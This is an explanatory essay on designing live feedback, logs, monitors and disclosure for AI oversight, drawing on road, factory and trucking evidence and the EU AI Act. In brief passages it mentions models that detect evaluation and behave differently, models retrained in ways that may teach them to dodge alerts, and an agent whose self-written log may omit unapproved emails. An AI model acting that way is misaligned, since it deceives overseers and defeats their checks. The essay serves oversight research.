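# Live feedback, logs and disclosure for overseeing AI systems: how they are designed and whether they work

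## What live feedback, logs and disclosure are, and who they serve

Live feedback is information about a system's behaviour that reaches someone while they can still act on it. Companies and lawmakers are now adding it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, as notices to users, alerts to staff, reports to authorities and public records. The idea is older than AI. A familiar example is the roadside radar sign, which shows approaching drivers their speed beside the speed limit.

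Under the Federal Highway Administration's manual of road signs, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the display hangs directly below the ordinary speed limit sign and stays blank when no vehicle approaches. The Maryland highway agency's *Guidelines for the Use of a Speed Feedback Sign (SFS)* (1999, revised 2022) are stricter. The display lights up only for drivers at least 3 mph over the limit, and it shows only the number, never a message such as "TOO FAST". The agency also calls the device a "voluntary speed compliance system". Voluntary compliance means keeping to a standard before anyone has applied a sanction, and the sign itself never issues a ticket. The agency expects that the readings may show where police should enforce the limit, and it advises periodic policing wherever a sign stays up for more than two weeks. Police presence does seem to matter, since speed trailers alone had the same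 effect as no treatment in a work-zone study cited by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

The sign has four parts: a published standard, which is a rule open to everyone about what behaviour is acceptable; a measurement to compare with it; a display; and a possible consequence. An AI system can have the same four. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set Claude to run a small office vending machine as an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing files. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount what followed. Claude found drinks that staff wanted and adjusted its stock to their tastes, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Fitted to that shop, the parts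 of the speed sign would look like this:

| Part | On the road | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | The speed limit | A rule that no item sells below cost |
| Measurement | The radar reading | Each sale price, beside what the item cost |
| Display | The driver's speed in lights | An alert to the shop's manager before the sale closes |
| Possible consequence | A ticket, if police follow up | The manager blocks the sale or suspends the agent |

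The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. A driver who reads the sign can slow down, but a person who reads an alert about an AI system may have no control over it. Speed and "below cost" have settled units, but there is no agreed measure of "misleading" or "unfair". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops for the US standards institute NIST, found that the field still lacked mature methods and even a common vocabulary. The highway agency owns the radar that measures drivers, whereas the organisation that runs an AI agent usually holds the measurements of its own agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which that organisation can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, while a firm whose website or tool the agent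 uses sees only the requests it receives.

A disclosure scheme can easily lack the fourth part, the consequence, and experience in other industries suggests that this makes it less effective. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals connect it with standard corrective actions. The US Food and Drug Administration can use what it learns about a drug to require a new warning label or take the drug off the market. Accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. These are analogies from a short position paper, and none involves an AI system.

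### Logs, monitors, notices and incident reports

Four terms recur in this field, and one example can show how they differ. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, and one night the agent starts attaching other candidates' files to its rejection emails.

A log is a record of events that the system writes automatically as it runs. It would hold a line for each email, with the time, recipient and attachment, whether or not anybody reads it. A monitor is software that examines the system's behaviour as it happens and raises an alert or stops the system. Here it might detect that the name on the file doesn't match the name on the email, and hold the message back. A notice is a message to the person the system is dealing with, for instance telling them that an AI system handled their application. An incident report goes to an authority, and only when a system has caused, or nearly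 caused, a defined kind of harm.

Laws define incidents differently. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the European Union's AI Act, which defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The leaked files might qualify as such a breach, but a near miss in which the monitor caught every email in time would not count as a serious incident.

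People most often confuse logs with monitors, which Chan and colleagues distinguish using the example of a text-messaging app. A moderation filter can delete a harmful message as soon as it appears without keeping a copy, while a chat log keeps every message but blocks none. In 2024, some cloud companies were already offering business customers language models with no stored record of their use, provided that automatic abuse checks ran live. This arrangement protects trade secrets and may well prevent harm, but it leaves investigators little evidence if harm does occur.

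### Who can act on the information

Users, the people who give an AI system its instructions, have the most direct powers. They can stop the system, refuse an action or switch to another provider, but they need information early enough to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent about to make an unusually large transaction could pause until the user explicitly approves it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

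An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system in its own work. (EU law calls this organisation the deployer and uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including importers.) An operator can respond to a fault by narrowing an agent's permissions, overriding a decision or switching the agent off. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, can repair the fault for all its customers at once. Operators depend on providers, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this works well, because an operator may have a legal duty to manage an agent's risks without receiving information that is timely or detailed enough to do so.

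Affected persons are people the system's actions are about or directed at, whether or not they use it, such as a rejected job applicant. They cannot switch the system off or choose a rival product, so their main option is to complain. Since August 2026, anyone can send the European Commission's AI Office a complaint about providers under its supervision, using a tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A separate confidential channel takes reports from people who work with providers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a lawsuit has to rest on some other EU law. They conclude that supervision falls almost entirely on the authorities.

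Those authorities have extensive powers on paper. They can inspect a company without warning, enter its premises and take product samples to reverse-engineer. They can order corrections, attach warnings, impose fines, and have a system withdrawn from further supply or recalled from operators who already have it. In some circumstances they can ask third parties to cut off the online interface through which customers reach the system. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a provider builds on its own model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

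The public has less power over any particular system, but journalists, researchers and competitors can compare products, and buyers can act on the comparison. Stein and colleagues observed in 2024 that civil society groups were driving most monitoring of AI systems in use and had exposed harms, although companies' control of the data limited what these groups could examine.

### Live, after an event, or at fixed intervals

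Information reaches these audiences at three times. Live information arrives while there is still time to change the action it concerns, like the roadside display or an alert that holds an email in the outbox. An alert that arrives one second after the email is sent is too late to be live for that email. Other information follows a triggering event, as an incident report does, usually within a legal deadline. The rest arrives on a fixed schedule, in quarterly statistics or an annual safety report.

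Live information suits rules that software can check on the spot. Chan and colleagues list limits on an agent's actions, tools and usage, and rules against leaking sensitive data. A monitor can flag only the problems it can recognise at that moment, so it can miss harms that emerge only over time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company trusts with its whole hiring process, from reading CVs to judging how the new staff perform. If the agent is biased, each decision may look defensible, and the pattern may emerge only when somebody compares many companies over a long period. Detecting that bias takes stored records and periodic analysis.

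Periodic reports have the opposite weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that EU authorities rely too much on documents that providers write before a product reaches the market and update from time to time. A report can be accurate when it is filed and still miss the agent's most serious effects, because those appear in places where the agent was not yet working. They would prefer authorities to continuously monitor how agents behave in use, and say this depends as much on staff and technical equipment as on better-drafted rules.

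### Why a test before release cannot do the same job

Providers commonly test AI systems before release. Rao and colleagues consider these tests valuable but argue for measuring again after release because testing has limits. Evaluators work mostly in controlled settings. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a passed test is only a sample of what the system may do. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

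Agents widen the gap because much of what an agent can do is determined after release. Users and operators may train the model further, connect it to outside services, or wrap it in software that keeps it working towards a goal. Chan and colleagues note that two agents built on the same model may have different tools and instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats operation and monitoring as a separate stage of an agent's life, partly because an agent's surroundings can change unpredictably even within a single session.

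Anthropic repeated the vending machine experiment some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent in the role of "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is anecdotal evidence from one system at two sites, and models have improved a good deal since late 2025. But the two trials differed in the place and the people, and a test in Anthropic's own offices could not have included the new ones.

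*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that facts about failures, operating conditions and exposure (how much a system has been used, and where) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start. A company that turns on logging after its first accident has no record of that accident. It also does not know how many uneventful runs came before, so it cannot work out how often the system fails.

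When an agent handles a person's errands, correspondence and money, a record of what the agent does is also a record of the person. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could abuse such records for surveillance. They propose collecting more information about riskier activities and less about safer ones.

### The EU AI Act's risk tiers and timetable

The EU's AI Act also sorts AI systems by risk, into four tiers according to a guide in the National Law Review. The Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act lists as needing strict controls, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in the third tier have only transparency duties. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes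 must carry a label. Most other software, such as spam filters, has almost no obligations. General-purpose models, the large models on which many products run, have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

The duties arrive in stages. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

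| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties to users; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August |
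| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Both high-risk dates are new. The duties for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Much of what companies lacked was technical standards, which were not ready. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer at Reed Smith, explained in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) that the Act sets out broad outcomes, and the standards are meant to give companies a clear list of how to reach them. The delay did not remove the duties, and breaching most of them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

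At the end of 2026, the duty to notify users is enforceable, but the duties to keep logs and monitor high-risk systems in use do not begin until December 2027. Providers of models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents. The high-risk category fits agents poorly because it depends on a system's intended use, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that many agents will fall outside it. For example, an office assistant that books travel and sends email may have to disclose that it is an AI, but the high-risk rules do not require anyone to keep a log of what it does.

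## What happens when people are shown live measurements: evidence from roads, factories and trucks

The EU's requirements to log and monitor high-risk AI systems have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how companies respond to them. Live measurement has a longer record on roads, in factories and in trucks. In all three, a device measures behaviour that a published standard limits, but the main audience differs. Roadside signs show drivers their own speed, anyone in China can look up a factory's emissions, and inspectors check American truck drivers' logs at the roadside.

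### Speed signs

NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Dynamic Speed Feedback Signs* (2021) pooled 43 American publications covering 204 sites. Average speed fell in 133 of 145 evaluations, stayed about the same in eight and rose in four. Drivers typically slowed by 2 to 4 mph. The average reduction was largest in school zones, at 3.21 mph, and smallest on curves, at 2.27 mph. By NHTSA's figures, a pedestrian struck at 42 mph has a 50% risk of dying, against 37% at 38 mph, so a few miles per hour can matter a good deal. The pooled results may somewhat overstate the signs' effect, because trials that find no effect are less likely to be published.

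Evidence on crashes is scarcer than evidence on speed. For FHWA's *Evaluation of Dynamic Speed Feedback Signs on Curves* (2015), a team from Iowa State University put signs at 22 curves on rural two-lane roads in seven states. The team chose curves with a record of speeding and crashes, and measured speeds before the signs went up and 1, 12 and 24 months after. Traffic was still slower at most sites after two years, and crashes fell by 5 to 7%, depending on the type of crash. The team also tracked control sites without signs, which matters because places chosen for a bad run of crashes tend to improve anyway. To discourage drivers from speeding up to get a high reading, the signs showed the speed limit instead of the driver's speed above a set maximum.

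In the work-zone study where a speed trailer alone had no effect, the researchers also tried parking a police car beside it, according to NHTSA's guide to road safety measures. Traffic then slowed about as much as it did with automatic speed cameras, and almost nobody drove more than 10 mph over the limit. The police car without the trailer also worked, but less well. So the display helped, but only when an officer was there to act on the speed it showed. The effect on speeds disappeared within 40 to 50 minutes after the measures were removed.

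That trailer's failure was unusual. In the pooled research, speeds fell at 45 of 52 work-zone sites. The evidence is mixed on whether the effect lasts after a sign is switched off. At eight sites where researchers kept measuring, drivers were still about 2 mph slower than before the sign was installed. Eight sites is a small sample, though, and NHTSA's guide reports that speeds rebounded quickly in several other studies. Drivers don't seem to grow used to a sign that stays in place, at least over several weeks. *A Comprehensive Review of Dynamic Speed Feedback Signs* (Mahmud, Babić and Gates, 2024) describes work-zone trials lasting three, five and seven weeks in which the effect held steady.

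Drivers may also slow down only near the device. Mahmud and colleagues report that vehicles in long work zones sped up again towards the end. Similarly, drivers brake for fixed speed cameras and accelerate once they have passed them, which *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) calls the "kangaroo effect". Speed signs do somewhat better than this suggests, since traffic beyond the sign was slower than traffic approaching it at 68% of the 88 sites where researchers compared the two.

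It is harder to establish why the signs work. They may inform drivers who had not noticed their speed, or they may make drivers suspect that police are near. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by adding a threat to the message, with mixed results. In an Arizona work zone, showing drivers their speed lowered the 85th-percentile speed (the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed) by 2 mph, and adding a warning of a possible fine increased the reduction to 3 mph. In South Carolina, a message announcing a minimum $200 fine did not work significantly better than politer messages. In a driving simulator, a sign warning of camera enforcement slowed people by 5 mph more than a speed display did. The threat seems to help, but none of these trials could remove it entirely, because drivers can infer from any radar sign that someone is interested in their speed.

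### Factories whose emissions were already public

In 2013 China's central government began requiring local authorities to publish the hourly emissions of large polluters beside the legal limit for each pollutant. By 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Although regulators and the public could see a breach almost as soon as it happened, more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

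For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) interviewed regulators and joined inspections to look into the reasons. Almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but it used a lot of energy, so managers sometimes switched it off. Punishing plants was slow because local officials had to confirm a breach on site, issue a warning and allow a month for improvement. They could impose a heavy penalty only if a second inspection found the problem unsolved. Local politicians also pressed officials not to hurt production and jobs. Public anger pushed officials the other way, since protests over pollution could end their careers.

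The researchers then tested whether complaints would change anything. From May to December 2020 they worked through a daily list of plants that had broken a limit, having assigned every plant at random to one of three groups:

- For one plant in seven, the control group, they did nothing.
- For five in seven, a volunteer complained privately, by direct message, official website or hotline to the regulator, or by telephone to the firm.
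- For the remaining seventh, a volunteer complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environment office.

The private and public complaints had essentially the same content. Neither gave officials emissions data they could not already see, but officials did learn from them that somebody objected to the emissions.

On an average day, 0.94% of control plants broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by about a quarter and public complaints by 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' exhaust by 12.2% and average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Many of the plants that improved dropped below 40% of the limit rather than staying just under it. This fits what the researchers had seen on inspections, where plants mostly complied by turning the equipment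 back on.

Public complaints differ from private ones in several ways, so the researchers also tested the effect of publicity alone. They hired a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise attracted fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the posts that got no extra likes and shares. Adding them raised the reply rate by about 6 percentage points, doubled the length of the replies, and made evidence of an on-site inspection more than 60% more common. Ten likes is very little public attention, but it was three or four times what pollution complaints posted by campaign groups usually received, and officials watching for unrest may have seen it as an early sign. Officials nearing the end of a five-year term, when promotions are decided, responded more strongly to the public posts. Threatening in a private message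 to take the matter to a higher level of government made no measurable difference.

These figures could mislead if officials neglected other plants while they dealt with complaints, or if plants tampered with their meters instead of cleaning up. To check for neglect, the researchers put 95% of plants into the complaint groups in some cities and only 70% in others. Control plants broke the limits no more often in the cities with more plants in the complaint groups. Air quality stations, which are independent of the factories' meters, recorded 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in those cities, although the result is only marginally significant. Tampering was difficult because a contractor chosen by the environment ministry installs each meter, cameras film it around the clock, and inspectors visit at least monthly. The researchers also looked for missing hours of data and implausibly low readings,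 and found no more of them among plants that faced complaints.

This is the strongest of the three bodies of evidence, because the researchers assigned plants at random across a whole country. But the control plants' emissions were public too, so the experiment measures the effect of someone using the published data, not the effect of publication alone. The 62% result may also owe much to Chinese officials' particular fear of protest, and the trial lasted only eight months.

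### Truck logs and the shift to faster driving

American rules limit truck drivers' working hours to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie. From 18 December 2017 the federal government required nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records hours automatically. In April 2018 it increased the penalties for drivers without a device. The Department of Transportation had forecast that such a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

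*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested that expectation using millions of roadside inspections and federal crash counts from before and after the mandate. The control group was eight of the largest trucking companies, which had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule changed little for them. Most small firms had waited. If their record changed after December 2017 while the large companies' did not, the mandate was the likely cause. This method is weaker than random assignment because small firms might have changed for some other reason at the same time, but the study adjusted for freight volume and the number of inspections.

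After the devices became mandatory, businesses with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and braking hard. Crashes among small firms did not fall relative to those among large companies and may have risen.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, gives the raw figures for these single-truck businesses. Before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections found an intentional hours violation. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and levelled off at 6.0% under strict enforcement. The three researchers suspect that some drivers kept cheating because inspections were rare. Unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018. That 43% increase, which is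 not adjusted for other changes, compares with 6.5% at the large companies.

The researchers attribute the shift to pay, since most long-distance drivers in the study earned according to how much they delivered. Suppose a driver had been covering a 660-mile run in 12 hours, at an average of 55 mph, but logging only 11. Once a device enforces the 11 hours, the driver must either average 60 mph or lose some pay. The device made long hours riskier to hide, but it did not report speeding. Criminologists call it offence displacement when monitoring makes one kind of rule-breaking harder and people turn to another kind that is monitored less closely. The study cannot show that individual drivers made this calculation, but the pattern fits, since unsafe driving rose most at the firms that had been least honest about hours.

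This substitution matters because research has found only a limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes. Some drivers may therefore have exchanged a less dangerous offence for a more dangerous one. It is uncertain how much this raised the number of crashes. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose 11.6% for single-truck businesses and 9% for firms with two to 20 trucks, and the study's co-author Andrew Balthrop thought that speeding and other unsafe driving had likely caused an increase. The published paper says only that crashes "may have increased". Its data end in September 2018, less than nine months after the mandate began, so it cannot show whether drivers and their customers later adjusted.

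Some companies found a way around the device. In 2022 a truck hit a slow-moving party bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, killing people on board. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the truck driver was exhausted after driving too long, and that the trucking company had created accounts in its logging system for drivers who did not exist, which allowed excess hours to be recorded under false names. In December 2025 the agency responsible for the devices overhauled its approval process after what CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* (2025) described as blatant tampering and fraud. A 2026 inspection drive across North America focused especially on log tampering. Inspectors checked 53,271 drivers and took 3,184 off the road, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*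 (2026). Truckers News' *Roadcheck results* counts 146 orders for tampering with a device and another 266 for false duty records. These counts include only what inspectors could detect at the roadside, where a well-made fictitious account is hard to spot.

### Conditions for success

Set side by side, the three schemes suggest four conditions under which live measurement changes behaviour for the better.

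| Condition | Speed signs | Factory emissions | Truck logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear standard | The posted limit | A legal concentration for each pollutant | A maximum number of hours |
| A measurement that tracks the harm | Closely: speed makes crashes more likely and more deadly | Closely: the meter reads the pollutant itself | Loosely: hours stand in for fatigue, which is one cause of crashes among several |
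| A recipient able to act | The driver, within seconds | The manager, by running equipment already installed | The driver, but only by earning less |
| A credible consequence | Slight, unless police are nearby | Slight, until complaints became public | Penalties, at infrequent inspections |
| Outcome | Speeds 2 to 4 mph lower | 62% fewer violations after public complaints | Fewer hours violations, no fewer crashes |

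The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. All three schemes had a clear standard, so comparing them cannot show how much clarity contributes. It is reasonable to think a clear standard is necessary, since a driver cannot obey a limit that nobody has set, but this is a logical argument that the schemes did not test.

The evidence that consequences change behavior is much stronger. In the Chinese experiment, every group of plants had the same limits, meters and published data, and only the complaints differed. Managers ignored the readings less often when a reading led to a private complaint, and far less often when the complaint was public and an official might have to answer for it. The work-zone study also supports this, on a much smaller scale.

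The rural curves are a partial exception. The signs there issued no tickets, yet they lowered speeds for two years and reduced crashes by a few per cent. NHTSA's guide concludes that signs work where drivers can perceive the need to slow down, and drivers approaching a sharp bend have their own reason to do so. A factory manager doesn't benefit in the same way from cleaner exhaust and saves money by polluting, and a trucker who obeys the hours limit loses pay. Information may therefore be enough when the person reading it would want to correct the problem anyway, but people who gain from breaking the rules will also need some pressure.

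How easy it was to comply may explain why behaviour shifted in one scheme and not in another. Chinese managers could comply by turning on a machine, which was both the easiest response to pressure and the one regulators wanted. Truck drivers had an easier alternative to complying, which was to drive faster. Before building any scheme, a designer could ask how the people being measured could most easily improve the reading.

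### How far this carries over to AI systems

These studies recorded changes in the behaviour of people, not AI systems, and the difference affects who needs to see the reading. A driver who reads a speed sign also controls the speed. In a factory, the pollution comes from a chimney, but the people who responded to complaints on Weibo were managers and officials. An AI system in use is more like the factory, because a display of its behaviour works mainly through the people who run, build or regulate it. In the vending machine shop, an alert about a sale below cost helps only if a manager reads it, cares about the loss and can block the sale.

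Developers can also pass the reading to the AI agent itself, for example by returning a message that an action has broken a rule. The agent may then change its behaviour, depending on its training and instructions. Studies of drivers are a poor guide to how it will respond, because an agent doesn't risk losing a licence or wages.

The operator's incentives therefore deserve as much attention as the display. A shop owner will probably welcome a warning that the shop is losing money on novelty cubes, as a driver welcomes one before a sharp bend. But if a sales agent increases sales by exaggerating what a product can do, an alert that goes only to the company running the agent is like the speed trailer without the police car, because the company profits from the exaggeration. The Chinese results suggest that such an alert would do more if it also reached people harmed by the exaggeration, or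 an authority that must answer publicly for ignoring it.

Measurement is the harder problem, because automatic readings can mislead even where the units are settled. In the Chinese data, the raw gas readings showed 12,596 violations during the experiment. Graduate students checked them by hand, without knowing which group each plant was in, and confirmed only 5,366, so more than half of the automatic flags were wrong. Many of the errors came from faulty meters, or from meters still running after a plant had stopped work. Software that flags an AI system's answers as "misleading" or "unfair" has no agreed measure, so its error rate could well be higher. A public count of such flags would wrongly accuse some companies. Some rules for AI agents, such as a cap on spending or a list of permitted tools, do come close to a speed limit, and the road evidence applies best to those.

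Overseers may be tempted to measure whatever software can count, as the truck mandate did. A rule that no item sells below cost would have caught the vending machine's discounted cubes, but it might well have missed the PlayStation that the machine later gave away, because a gift is not a sale. Companies could also unintentionally shift harm to where it isn't measured. A company that judges an agent by the number of complaints may make complaining harder, and a provider that keeps retraining a model until its alerts stop may teach the model to avoid the alerts while causing the same harm. The shift would then be harder to notice than a speeding truck, because it happens inside the system.

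The truck researchers noticed this only because they had other records. Inspectors were already recording unsafe driving, and a federal agency was counting crashes, for reasons unconnected with the logging devices. If the researchers had looked only at hours violations, the mandate would have looked like a clear success. The researchers in China likewise compared the factories' own meters with air quality stations that no factory controlled. A scheme for overseeing AI also needs records that the monitored company does not produce through the same software, such as refunds, customer complaints to an outside body or, for the shop, a stock count and the cash in the machine at the end of the month.

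## Writing a standard that a record can be checked against

A radar sign makes it easy to judge whether a driver is speeding, because the limit is a number and everyone knows which road it covers. Companies usually describe their AI systems much more loosely. A firm may write in a tender that its agent is safe, or that a person approves every email the agent sends outside the firm. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such statements as they stand, however good the firm's records are.

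"Our agent is safe" can't be checked against a record because it names no behaviour that would count as unsafe. "A person approves every external email" is more specific, but it doesn't define approval. An auditor would have to decide whether clicking "OK" in a chat window counts, whether one approval can cover ten emails to the same client, and whether an approval still holds if someone then swaps the attachment. Two honest auditors could decide differently and reach opposite results from the same records, and a firm that had already seen the records could choose the answers that suited it.

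### Four things to settle first

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which fixes what findings lead to what verdict.

The approach comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. Naming the writer of each record matters more with AI agents, because an agent often records its own approvals.

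In Zhao's example, a firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. Two other pieces of software keep their own records. An authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, once a signed-in person has approved them. A mail gateway delivers every email that leaves the firm. The table shows the firm's statement with the four elements filled in, alongside the vending machine shop for comparison.

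| Element | Email agent | Vending machine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before sending, a person approves a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment | Version 1: no item goes to a customer for less than the shop paid for it |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Every item sold or given away in March |
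| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent); grants (authorisation server); deliveries (mail gateway) | Prices (the agent); payments (card company); costs (suppliers' invoices); stock count (staff) |
| Decision rule | One delivery without a grant contradicts the claim; support needs a grant for every delivery | One item below cost contradicts the claim; support needs sales and gifts to account for all missing stock |

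The new email claim is weaker than the old sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient, and covers a single month. Customers who read "a person approves every external email" probably imagine something stronger. But they lose little real assurance, because the firm could never have demonstrated the stronger version, and readers can now see what the claim omits.

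### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An audit of such a claim has three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* when the records show that at least one action it covers broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and all of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

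It takes much more evidence to support a claim than to contradict it. If someone claims that every car on a road kept to the speed limit in March, one reliable reading over the limit disproves the claim, but a thousand readings under the limit do not prove it unless the radar caught every car.

Zhao proves the same point for agents in a simple model where the firm may omit actions from its own log but never invents any, and outside records such as the gateway's are accurate. If an agent's log for March lists two emails, each with a valid grant, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent one without a grant that the log omits. Any method that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a hidden email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there was not, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log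 does not help, because an unaltered log may still be incomplete. The gateway's record would show the extra email, unless the agent could send mail by another route.

### Three emails from one agent

Zhao invented the example's records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it would work in a real firm.

The firm's settings alone are not enough to show whether the claim is true, because the claim is about what the agent did in March and the settings only show what it could do. They include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer.

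On 4 March the agent sent the email labelled tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved that grant for that recipient and file. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The gateway also computes a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the hash matches the approved one. The agent, the authorisation server and the gateway each wrote their own record and the three agree, so tx-19 conforms to the policy, but this doesn't show whether the agent's other actions in March did.

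Two days later the agent sends tx-23 to a press address, after a confirmation appears under the user's account in the agent's chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete for the period, tx-23 breaches P-7 and contradicts the claim for the whole month. P-7 requires a grant, and the only trace of approval is a line that the agent's own interface wrote. The verdict doesn't settle who is legally responsible or what the user intended, and the user may well have wanted the email sent.

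The agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its data to new storage. A grant may have existed even though no record of it survives, so reporting a breach would be a mistake. The auditor classifies the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

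This is fair to the firm but gives it an incentive to lose any log that might show a breach, because the question then stays open. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing but does not answer. One solution is to penalise the missing record itself. American regulators did this with trucks when they raised the penalties for driving without a logging device, which apply whether or not the driver has worked too long.

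### What the technical standards fix

Companies might look to technical standards for ready-made policies and decision rules. In the EU, a standard becomes "harmonised" if the European Commission requests it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that companies following it comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had delivered one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

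The high-risk duties will start on their new dates whether or not the other standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 12, on logging, needs a standard to supply the details. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, to help spot risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the operator monitor its use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the article prescribes no format and no fields. Only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, does the Act list what the log must contain, including the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match.

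Two unfinished standards would fill in the rest. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical groundwork, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, ties it to the AI Act. A draft of the international standard, summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It lists details to record, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and timestamps, and includes a sample data structure without requiring its use. The contents page of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs.

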